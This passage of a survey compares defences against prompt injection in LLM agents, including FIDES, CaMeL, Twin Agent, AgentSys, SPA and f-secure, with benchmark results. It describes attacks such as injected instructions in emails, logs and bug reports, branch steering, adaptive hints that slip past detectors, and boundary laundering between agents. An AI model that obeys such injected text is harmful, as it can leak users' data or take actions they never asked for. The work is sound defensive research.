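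The number of bits a message can carry depends on how many outcomes the privileged agent can tell apart, including denials and errors. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a filter that passes on only requests from a declared set D and returns a denial for anything else. Each message carries up to log2(|D| + 1) bits, where the 1 counts the denial. Similarly, a yes/no question that can also end in an error has three outcomes, so its answer carries up to 1.58 bits.

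Any text sent with the answer adds to the amount of information that can get through. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, built a filter that blocks a message between agents, cuts it to two sentences or passes it on unchanged. They calculate that this three-way decision carries at most log2(3) bits, but that limit doesn't cover the text of the messages the filter passes on, which the next agent also reads. Attacks reworded to avoid the filter's list of suspicious phrases succeeded in 57–67% of runs on three models, about as often as with no filter.

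### Why FIDES treats a yes/no differently from a sentence

Costa and colleagues made capacity part of the rules in FIDES, their system for labelling data by where it came from. FIDES can also record each item's type, and it ranks the types by how much they can carry:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

The symbol ⊑ means that the type on the left ranks at or below the type on the right. The first two types have a fixed maximum capacity, while free text has no maximum. A developer can then write a policy that lets an untrusted yes/no, but not untrusted free text, contribute to an important action.

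In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them asks for a meeting:

1. The privileged agent fetches the emails into a variable, without seeing them.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers yes or no to whether there is a meeting request.
3. The privileged agent looks at that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details of the meeting into a second variable.
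5. The privileged agent passes this variable, unread, to the calendar tool.

The privileged agent receives one bit from the emails, a yes or no. This breaks the strict rule that only trusted inputs may lead to a tool call, but Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule here because one bit is unlikely to cause an injection by itself. The outsider still controls the details of the event, like anyone who sends a meeting request.

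The ranking doesn't account for repeated answers. When FIDES combines two items, the result gets the higher-ranked of their types, so a yes/no combined with another yes/no is still labelled yes/no. After twenty questions the label is the same as after one, although the answers together can carry 20 bits. A developer who wants to limit an outsider to one bit would have to limit the number of questions as well.

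Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo without constrained decoding, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. These results therefore don't test the one-bit policy.

### Turning a document into a form

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* tests hand-offs in which the quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers, choices from a developer-vetted list, and short lists of these. Free text can go only into variables that the privileged agent can't read. The researchers built three agents for tasks in which the privileged agent needs information about the untrusted text.

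| Agent | What crosses to the privileged agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | Time slots from a fixed set | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | Type of bug, scope of the fix and suspicious lines of code | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

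The researchers used one fixed injected text for each agent. No wording fits into a score from 0 to 10, so testing only one is less of a limitation here than it would be for a filter, which a different wording might get past. A whole number with no upper limit is less clearly safe, since a long enough number could encode a sentence, although the privileged agent would have to decode it. The researchers keep lists short to prevent attacks of this kind.

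How much a fixed form reduces an agent's performance depends on how well the form can express what the task requires. Scores and time slots were enough for shopping and scheduling. A bug report explains in words what went wrong, and without those words the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. The form for bug reports also took considerable testing to design, and a developer might have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

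The bug-fixing agent also shows that capacity is a limited measure of danger. In its form, each suspicious region has a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one region can carry about 34 bits, so ten regions can carry about 340. A 50-character message can carry roughly as much, but unlike the list of regions, it could contain an instruction.

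The researchers don't claim to prevent deception. An outsider could report a bug that doesn't exist, and the form could then lead the agent to change working code, perhaps the code that checks passwords. The attack test checked only for an unrelated file requested in the injected text, so it wouldn't have counted this as a successful attack.

The scheduling agent may also be vulnerable after it saves a meeting. It copies the meeting's description from a variable into the user's calendar without reading it, but the privileged agent is allowed to read that calendar. The next time the privileged agent schedules a meeting, it could read the outsider's text there and treat it as trusted. The researchers tested each simulated pair of people on a single email thread, which wouldn't reveal this problem. To avoid it, the software would have to keep treating the description as untrusted after saving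 it.

### Forms with text fields

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows text in the form, but before each tool call the main agent must choose which fields to get back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's output and fills in the form, and is then discarded along with everything else it read.

Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as validated against the requested form, but under their rule for accepting a result, the main agent checks only that it is a valid JSON object. A worker could therefore add a field that nobody requested, and even a requested name could include an instruction. The paper acknowledges the risk from text fields.

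The workers can also use tools, so they aren't fully quarantined. When a worker requests a tool that could change something, a separate model compares the request with the user's task, without seeing any tool output. If it refuses the request, another model removes instruction-like text from the output and the worker starts again. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the parts of the system contributed as follows:

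| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Checks without separate workers | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Separate workers without checks | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Full system | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the protection comes from using separate workers, although the form could have carried an instruction. A worker looking for an email address is unlikely to return a command, just as a summariser is unlikely to keep an irrelevant one. The 2.2% includes some malicious tool calls that ran inside the workers, so it doesn't measure the hand-off alone.

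Adaptive attacks aimed at the form succeeded a little more often. A handwritten one raised the attack success rate against the full system to 1.4%, and an automated method that kept rewriting the attack raised it to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. These rates are low for a model as old as GPT-4o-mini, but an injected instruction can still occasionally get through AgentSys, which would be impossible if the form had no text fields.

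### A hint of 100 characters

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) keeps free text but makes it short. Three of the researchers had also worked on type-directed privilege separation, and they wanted a design that didn't need a new form for every task. They assume that an injection has to be fairly long to persuade a recent model, and that the information an agent needs for its next step is usually short.

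The hints can be short because the quarantined agent sees everything the privileged agent has done so far. It sends only what is missing, much as video compression stores the changes between frames instead of every frame in full. For bug fixing, each step works like this:

1. The quarantined agent reads the bug report and the privileged agent's history.
2. It sends one fact from the report in at most 100 characters, or nothing if the privileged agent already has what it needs.
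3. The software cuts or blocks a hint that is too long, and a detector, which is another language model, blocks one that looks like an injection.
4. The privileged agent, whose prompt warns it not to treat hints as commands, runs one command.
5. Both agents see the result.

Hu and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench-injected, a set of 232 real bug reports to which they had added instructions to write a code into a file or delete a file. They also used AgentDojo, with hints of up to 200 characters, and 60 business tasks from the DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark, with hints of up to 100 characters.

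| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-injected, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
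| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The design with no communication solved nothing because its privileged agent never learned what was broken, so it is more a baseline than a serious alternative. The form for bug reports is a better comparison, since it was also tested with GPT-5.2 on a similar selection of bugs. With the form, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs than it did without it, while Twin Agent fixed slightly more than the undefended agent.

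CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading anything untrusted, completed half as many AgentDojo tasks as Twin Agent. Hu and colleagues had cut CaMeL's allowed retries from ten to three to save computation, and they say this lowered its score from the roughly 35% that its creators reported. Even 35% would be far below Twin Agent's score. Wen and colleagues got a similar 30% for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but its planner never reads the hints that could mislead it.

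Twin Agent completed 66.7% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent, but this loss doesn't show in its AgentDojo average because gains in the other three environments offset it. The DecodingTrust-Agent results are less precise than they look, because 3.3% of 60 tasks is only two.

### When the attacker knows about the hint

None of those attacks took Twin Agent's design into account, so Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing version. In the first stage, an automated method rewrote candidate hints up to 100 times to get past the detector and persuade the privileged agent. Ten runs for each of two goals produced 20 optimised hints. In single-step tests, none of these hints led the privileged agent to take the harmful action.

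In the second stage, the bug report contained an instruction for the quarantined agent to forward a chosen hint word for word. The agent did so every time. An outsider can therefore decide exactly what the hint contains, and the only remaining protections are the length limit, the detector and the privileged agent's judgement.

In full runs that combined both stages, the privileged agent took the harmful action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 runs, and the agent took the harmful action in about one in five of those. The difference from the single-step result suggests that testing one step at a time underestimates the risk, since a full run gives the attacker many chances to send a hint.

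Hu and colleagues reran the 11 failed cases five times each and saw no further failures in 55 runs. They conclude that the failures were random, which seems right, but an outsider could still exploit random failures by filing more than one bug report. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about half the time. A better attack could also succeed more often, because Hu and colleagues didn't optimise theirs over whole runs, which would have cost too much.

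In the failed run that the paper describes in detail, the hint contained no command. It reported a false problem whose obvious fix was the change the outsider wanted. The privileged agent inspected the file and searched the project for any sign that the change was necessary, and eventually made it anyway. A detector that looks for instructions would find little in a hint like this. The hint is closer to influence survival than to instruction survival, even though it had enough room for an instruction.

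### How short is short enough?

Hu and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the hint from 50 to 200 characters and tried hints with no limit. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful. They had predicted this trade-off, and it means a developer can adjust the balance by changing the length limit.

The samples are too small to identify the best setting. Hu and colleagues measured the share of bugs fixed on 20 cases, so each case changes the result by five percentage points. They estimated attack success from ten runs of the automated method. They chose 100 characters for bug fixing and 200 for AgentDojo, but the experiment used only bug fixing, so it is little help in choosing a length for a travel or banking agent.

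The main results also depend on protections other than short messages. In a separate comparison on a subset of the bugs, the detector and the warning in the privileged agent's prompt each improved security, and using both worked best. The 0.0% and 4.7% therefore reflect all the protections combined. Together, they roughly doubled the cost of each bug fix when messages were limited to 50 or 100 characters.

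Hu and colleagues state that the design provides no formal guarantees and that stronger attacks might defeat it, which is more accurate than their claim that it is secure by design. The 100-character limit is more than three times the 30 characters that Willison thought might be enough for a creative attacker, and it works only as long as injections that short are unlikely to succeed against the privileged agent's model. Developers who switch to a weaker model would need to test the limit again.

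### The wrong answer in the right format

A model that can only choose from a fixed list of answers may still choose the one an attacker wants. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini as an assistant to a company's security team. The model read records of network activity and labelled each as benign, suspicious or malicious. Attackers write parts of these records, for example when they type a username into a login page, so they can put instructions to the model in the record of their own attack.

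When the model could output only one of three labels, text that falsely claimed to come from the security staff still got it to label 33% of 120 malicious records benign. A choice among three labels carries at most 1.58 bits, but the attacker only needed the model to choose "benign". When the model had to describe each record using fixed templates, text that imitated the log's structure misled it in 38% of cases, down from 96% with no defence.

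Restricting the output helped on average but not in every case. When Pandey and Bhujang marked the fields as untrusted and let the model answer freely, false claims of authority worked only 15% of the time. When they also made the model choose from fixed labels, this rose to 33%, a statistically significant increase. They suggest that forcing a choice between two answers led the model to label more cases benign, but their listed labels include "suspicious" as a middle option, so the cause is unclear. They also restricted the answer only after the model had read the false claim and been influenced by it.

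How often injected directives change a model's answers depends heavily on the model. *OI-Bench* (2026) measures this with multiple-choice questions. In one set of questions, directives succeeded 2–3% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, whichever of four kinds of pressure they used. With three other models, the most effective kind succeeded 21–26% of the time. A developer can therefore reduce wrong answers by choosing a more robust quarantined model, although this adds nothing to the protection that a fixed format already gives against instructions.

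### When a yes or no selects the next action

A wrong answer does more damage when it decides what an agent does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model never sees the screen, so it writes a plan in advance with a branch for each situation it expects. While the plan runs, quarantined models describe the screen and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. Ordinary code then follows the branch that matches the answer.

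An advertisement that looks like a cookie banner can produce a false yes when the plan checks for a banner. The agent then follows the plan's usual steps for closing one and clicks on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The outsider only selects a part of the plan that the privileged model wrote for a different situation.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on 74 attacks, some of which changed a value instead of a branch. The design failed against 65, while an ordinary agent with no separation failed against 67. The researchers chose the attacks to exploit this weakness, so the result doesn't mean that separation is useless in general. The 65 also include most of a small group of attacks meant to add an action outside the plan. A fixed plan should have prevented these,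 and it is unclear why they succeeded.

Their own system, COBRA, is designed to tolerate some wrong answers by limiting what each one can lead to. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the privileged model specifies which sites each branch may contact and which values it may send. Other software then checks every outgoing request against those limits. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

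The protection depends on how precise the limits are. On a different benchmark, when COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted, all 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. When it had a list of each site's operations, it blocked them. The privileged model also has to write the limits correctly. It did so in 28 of the 30 cases checked, and in one of the other two it allowed something the user hadn't authorised.

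Sometimes only the untrusted text contains the value the task needs, such as a delivery address in a stored customer record. COBRA is designed to ask the user for the value before it starts. In a test of 11 such tasks, it completed 10 when the user supplied the value. When the user told it to use the record instead, it stopped safely every time without completing the task.

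## How does information-flow control treat a summary?

Information-flow control gives every piece of data a label that records how much the system trusts it and who may read it, and carries that label through each step an agent takes. A summary inherits the labels of the text it summarises, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted even if it reads like an ordinary note. Systems built this way have stopped nearly every attack in their tests, but they complete fewer tasks, largely because many tasks require the privileged agent to act on what a stranger has written.

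### Labels and the join rule

An integrity label records how far the system trusts a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two such labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, in this order:

T ⊑ U

Here ⊑ orders labels from less to more restrictive. Confidentiality labels are ordered this way by secrecy. They can be as simple as "public" and "secret", or they can list who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. The join is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, this gives:

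- T ⊔ T = T
- T ⊔ U = U
- U ⊔ U = U

The join of two lists of readers contains only the people on both. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

Now suppose a model receives the user's request, two emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, and writes a summary of the emails. The summary's integrity label is

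T ⊔ T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

The label doesn't depend on the summary's wording, so a harmless summary and a hostile one get the same label. A summary of that summary is also labelled U. A chain of summarisers may dilute an injected instruction, as Mahoney and colleagues found, but it never produces trusted text. Girrens and Wang (2026) apply the rule to this case in *SPA*: summarising a low-integrity email gives a low-integrity summary, so nobody can use a quarantined model to "launder" an outsider's text.

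The rule is strict because nobody can reliably trace which parts of a model's input affected its output, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as an open problem. To be safe, the system has to assume that every part did. One advantage is that the system doesn't have to recognise the injected instruction. The rule also covers influence survival, since a false account number in a summary gets the label U just as a command would. The disadvantage is that every honest summary of outside text gets the same label and the same restrictions.

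### How FIDES tracks a summary

Labels protect nothing until something checks them. In FIDES, the Microsoft system from 2025, the check comes before each tool call. Papers on these designs call the privileged agent's model the planner, and Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES controls what the planner reads:

1. FIDES labels every message. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start as trusted and public. Tools label their results, field by field if necessary, so the time an email arrived can be trusted while its text is not.
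2. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context, which is the join of everything the planner has read so far. A field that wouldn't make the context more restricted goes straight into the conversation. FIDES puts any other field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can send a question about a variable to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. Its label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables the quarantined model read.
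4. The planner can also inspect a variable, which means reading its contents. The planner's context then takes on the variable's label and keeps it.
5. Before a tool runs, FIDES fills in the contents of any variables in the request and checks all the labels against the tool's policy. If the check fails, FIDES blocks the call and tells the planner, which can try another approach.

Willison's original pattern hid everything from the planner that an outsider might have written or changed. FIDES hides only the fields that would taint the planner's context, so the planner can still use the rest.

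Two policies provide most of the protection. One allows a consequential action only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. The other allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. On its own, the second policy limits what an injected instruction can leak but doesn't stop the instruction. In a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri and colleagues require calls to tools that send data to satisfy only one of the two policies. A user can therefore ask the agent to share a document with someone new, because the request is trusted. An agent that has read a stranger's email can still reply to people who already have access to the information it sends.

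A policy can also set different rules for different parts of a tool call. For sending a message, it can require that the choice of tool and the recipient come from trusted information, yet allow untrusted text in the message itself. An agent can then send a summary of untrusted text without that text affecting who receives it.

### Three emails and a Slack message

Costa and colleagues use the example of a request to summarise the top three emails in a mailbox and send the summary to someone on Slack. They apply an informal policy under which a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs, and compare three planners.

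| Planner | Steps | What the planner has read before sending | Does the call satisfy the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Read the emails, write the summary, send it | The emails | No |
| Variables with inspection | Read the emails into a variable, inspect it, write the summary, send it | The emails | No |
| Variables with a quarantined model | Read the emails into a variable, have the quarantined model write a summary into a second variable, send that variable | Only the names of the variables | Yes |

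The basic planner fails even if all three emails are harmless, because it decides to send the message after reading text that could have contained an injected instruction. Putting the emails in a variable doesn't help if the planner then reads its contents. With the quarantined model, the planner can work out the whole sequence from the user's request, including that it needs to send a summary and to whom, without seeing what the summary contains.

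The summary that arrives on Slack is still untrusted. One of the emails could contain an instruction that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the planner would send it. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could prevent this by requiring the action's arguments to be trusted as well. But then the agent could never send anyone a summary of a stranger's email, which is what the user asked it to do. The looser policy protects the choice of action, but the person reading the message has to judge whether the summary is accurate.

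### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested these designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates in the table are averages across the benchmark's four environments, measured without an attack.

| Planner | Successful injections, checks off | Successful injections, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
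| Variables, no inspection or quarantined model | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With the checks off, 21 attacks got past FIDES because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting an untrusted variable and then continuing its task. That is no better than the simple defence of having the agent choose its tools in advance, which let through 20. So besides offering the planner a quarantined model, a system must either stop the planner from reading untrusted variables or limit what it can do after reading them.

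The zeros leave out some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful. With the checks on, the benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES and 14 against the planner that couldn't inspect its variables. Costa and colleagues reviewed these by hand and removed the ones they considered misjudged. In some, the policy had blocked the tool call. In others, the policy allowed the action, such as a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing. In a third group, the injection changed some text without changing what the agent did or revealing confidential data. Excluding that group is reasonable in a test of hijacked actions, but it means the zeros don't rule out influence survival.

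AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted, an advantage the labels wouldn't have in real use. The experiment shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test how well a developer would label a real mailbox.

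With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The comparison is fair because both planners faced the same rules, but anyone deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also want to compare it with an agent that has no defence. With GPT-4o, that agent completed 84.3% of tasks and FIDES completed 50.0%. The paper's headline figure, a drop in task completion of only 6.3%, is for o1 with the policy checks off. The equivalent drop for GPT-4o is 23.7%.

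Much of the gap between the two models comes from how well they handle variables. GPT-4o confused variable names and didn't consistently use the quarantined model when it needed to. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. The basic planner completed 73%, more than FIDES with GPT-4o, because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks.

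FIDES completed about four percentage points more tasks than the planner that had neither the quarantined model nor the option to inspect. That gap understates the value of these two features, because some of the simpler planner's successes were luck. It sometimes guessed a value it couldn't see, and it passed some AgentDojo tasks by doing nothing.

### CaMeL writes the plan as code

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also keeps untrusted text out of the planner's context, but its planner writes a complete program before any tool runs. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The planner sees only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

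1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, in the format of an email address.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

A custom interpreter then runs the program. It tags each value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. The email is untrusted, so the address taken from it is untrusted too. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user's policies already treat the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the reminder. If not, it can prompt the user.

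Willison's original pattern had no such check on an address that the quarantined model extracted. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on adding more AI. The policies are ordinary Python functions. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each one examines a tool call and its arguments and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. Girrens and Wang point out that such functions can express rules that a simple comparison of labels can't, but that the protection then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

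A summary in CaMeL is a value in the program. The program can pass it to a tool, store it, or choose between branches based on its contents, but the planner never reads it and can't add steps in response. In FIDES, the planner can read the summary, but doing so restricts what it can do next.

### When a summary becomes another agent's instructions

Both designs can lose track of a summary when one agent passes it to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator takes the user's request, a database agent looks up information, and a notification agent sends messages by email or Slack. The user asks for a Slack message to a colleague summarizing all the job applicants, but an outsider has planted an instruction in the database.

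The orchestrator gets the records from the database agent, has its quarantined model summarise them, and stores the summary in a variable that its planner never reads. So far, CaMeL has worked as intended. The orchestrator's program then inserts the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treats everything from the orchestrator as its user's request, so its planner reads the summary as trusted text. The notification agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

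Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. No agent broke its own rules. The orchestrator had correctly tracked the summary as untrusted, but the message format had no place to record that, so the notification agent treated the request as trusted. CaMeL still protected each agent from text that arrived through its own tools. The attack failed in all five trials of another set-up, where it needed to make the database agent query a private database.

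The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts. One contains instructions written from trusted information, which the receiving planner reads. The other contains untrusted values with their tags, which the receiving program can use but its planner can't read. The orchestrator can then instruct the notification agent to send "the attached summary" to the colleague without exposing that agent's planner to the summary's text.

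The team extended AgentDojo to systems with several agents and ran it with five models. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence that laundering is common, and the purpose-built example is better evidence that it can happen. Although it was built for the purpose, the example is an ordinary delegation that many agent systems perform all the time. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks than the less protected versions, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

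### Earlier versions of the idea

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents f-secure, which splits an agent into a planner that writes one step at a time, an executor that carries out each step, and a monitor that checks labels. When a user asks for a summary of an untrusted file, the executor reads the file and the monitor blocks its contents from reaching the planner. The planner can still write a second step that refers to the file as "the output of step 1" and has a separate model summarise it. The summary then goes to the user without passing through the planner.

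The monitor checks each item in a result separately. In one example, the user wants the agent to notify a manager if any budget in the company's emails exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from co-workers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner only the co-workers' emails, which is enough for it to send the notification. If the $1,024 figure had come from an outside supplier, the planner wouldn't have seen it and would have had no reason to notify anyone.

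Labels in f-secure also carry over when text is added to a file. When the agent adds an untrusted medical file to a trusted clinical one, the combined file becomes untrusted. An injected instruction from the medical file then can't reach the planner through a document that the user's organisation seems to have written.

On InjecAgent, f-secure reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models tested. An ordinary agent was vulnerable to 17.4% to 51.6% of the plain attacks, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues labelled every tool result in this test as untrusted, so no attack reached the planner and the 0% rate follows almost directly from the design. On three general tool-use benchmarks, f-secure with GPT-4 Turbo completed as many tasks as the ordinary agent or slightly more. Those benchmarks measure whether an agent uses its tools correctly, so they are probably weak evidence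 of how f-secure performs when the next step depends on an outsider's text.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model writing the summary remains vulnerable. A web page could contain an instruction not to summarise anything, and the model might follow it. Girrens and Wang point out that f-secure also doesn't check the integrity of every argument to a tool, such as the account number in a payment.

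### Dropping the sources that didn't matter

Because the join rule can only make labels more restrictive, a long-running agent can end up with everything marked untrusted. Security researchers call this label creep. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce label creep by identifying which sources an answer needed.

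Suppose a user asks how many people live in New York, and a search returns a trusted page that gives 8.4 million and an untrusted page that gives about 8 million. The join rule makes any answer based on both pages untrusted. The permissive method first has the model answer from both. It then measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer y to the question x from the trusted page alone. If C is the full set of documents and C′ is the trusted part, the method accepts C′ when

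U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ

U measures how well the model predicts the answer from the documents it has, and λ is the largest drop in U that the developer will accept. If the trusted page passes, the method discards the first answer and has the model write a new one from the trusted page only. The new answer gets the label T.

The method is safe because a model writes the answer again. An attacker might cause the comparison to mark an important document as irrelevant, but the model that writes the final answer won't have seen that document. The mistake can make the answer worse without letting untrusted text into it. Asking a model which sources it had used, then relabelling the original answer to match, would not give this protection.

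Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short conversations with an assistant. The trusted source was enough in 20 of them, and of those 20, the method found a better label in 17 with a small Llama 2 model and 19 with a large one. The rates were lower on questions about pairs of news articles, about 57% for the small model and 39% for the large one.

In the other 20 conversations, the answer needed the untrusted source, so the label couldn't improve. Most hand-offs from a quarantined agent are like this. For example, a stranger's email can't be summarised without using the email. Permissive labelling is more useful when an agent has searched several places and the results include an untrusted page that the answer doesn't need.

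Under this method, an answer from an untrusted source can also be trusted if a trusted source repeats it. In Siddiqui and colleagues' example, an IT administrator confirms a suggestion from an untrusted website, so the answer can be trusted. This works well if the administrator has checked the suggestion. But a colleague might forward a stranger's email without reading it, and a system that trusts everything from colleagues would trust that email too.

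### Summaries that an agent keeps

The label matters even more when an agent saves a summary, because an agent in a later session may treat it as trusted, as happened in Unit 42's test of Amazon Bedrock. SPA, the design by Girrens and Wang, prevents this by storing each result with its original label.

In one example, a user asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an injected instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. SPA's planner receives only a description of the invoice, which it wrote on Monday before any tool ran, with details such as the expected type of result and its fields. From this description, the planner can write a plan to retrieve the invoice and pay it. When SPA checks the plan, it restores the invoice's untrusted label and rejects the payment if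 the payment tool requires trusted input.

SPA checks the whole plan before it runs any tool, and it never lets the planner revise a rejected plan. If a plan contains a condition that depends on untrusted data, SPA treats every step in both branches as untrusted. An outsider who tricks a quarantined model into a false "yes" therefore can't use that answer to trigger a tool that requires trusted input, as the branch-steering attacks on CaMeL did. The same rule also blocks legitimate actions, such as creating a calendar event because an email asked for a meeting, if the calendar tool requires trusted input.

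Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into several requests.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

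On AgentDojo, writing the plan in advance provided almost all the protection. The label checks stopped the four attacks, out of 949, that still succeeded. All four targeted the same banking task, and the checks lowered task completion by 24 percentage points. In the test with several requests, the benchmark probably misjudged two of the attacks it counted as successful with the checks on, because SPA had rejected the plan in both cases.

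This trade looks poor on AgentDojo, whose attacks mostly try to give the agent a new task, which a fixed plan already prevents. Few resemble the invoice example, where the plan is correct and only the account number is wrong. Girrens and Wang say that their attack was also a weak test of stored text. When they let the planner read the stored values with the label checks off, attack success rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%, and completed tasks rose from 62.5% to 65.9%. An attack designed for stored summaries would better show how much the labels help.

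Hiding the stored values didn't stop the agent from using them. With the label checks on, the agent retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed, or 73.4% when including the cases where the earlier request had failed to save anything.

Agents can also leave a summary in an ordinary file. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that stores a label with each file and adds it to the label of any later command that reads the file, even in another session. Each file has one label for all its contents, so a single untrusted paragraph in a long set of notes makes the whole file untrusted.

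### When the next step depends on the summary

The designs differ in what they do when the planner can't choose its next action without knowing what the untrusted text contains.

| Design | Can the planner read an untrusted summary? | What happens if the next step depends on it? |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Yes, by inspecting the variable | The planner can continue, but the policy blocks consequential actions |
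| CaMeL | No | The program can follow a branch written in advance |
| f-secure | No | The planner continues without it |
| SPA | No, even in later requests | The plan can branch, but tools in the branch must accept untrusted input |

How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. It does in only 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. A system that blocks payments triggered by a file's contents can't complete such a task without help, even though it is applying its policy correctly.

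Sometimes the planner can complete a task without the hidden text. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if a transaction looks suspicious. The transaction's description was hidden in a variable, but its amount and date were visible. The planner treated the amount as suspicious and changed the password. The task counted as a success and no policy was broken, though reading the description might have given the planner better grounds for the decision.

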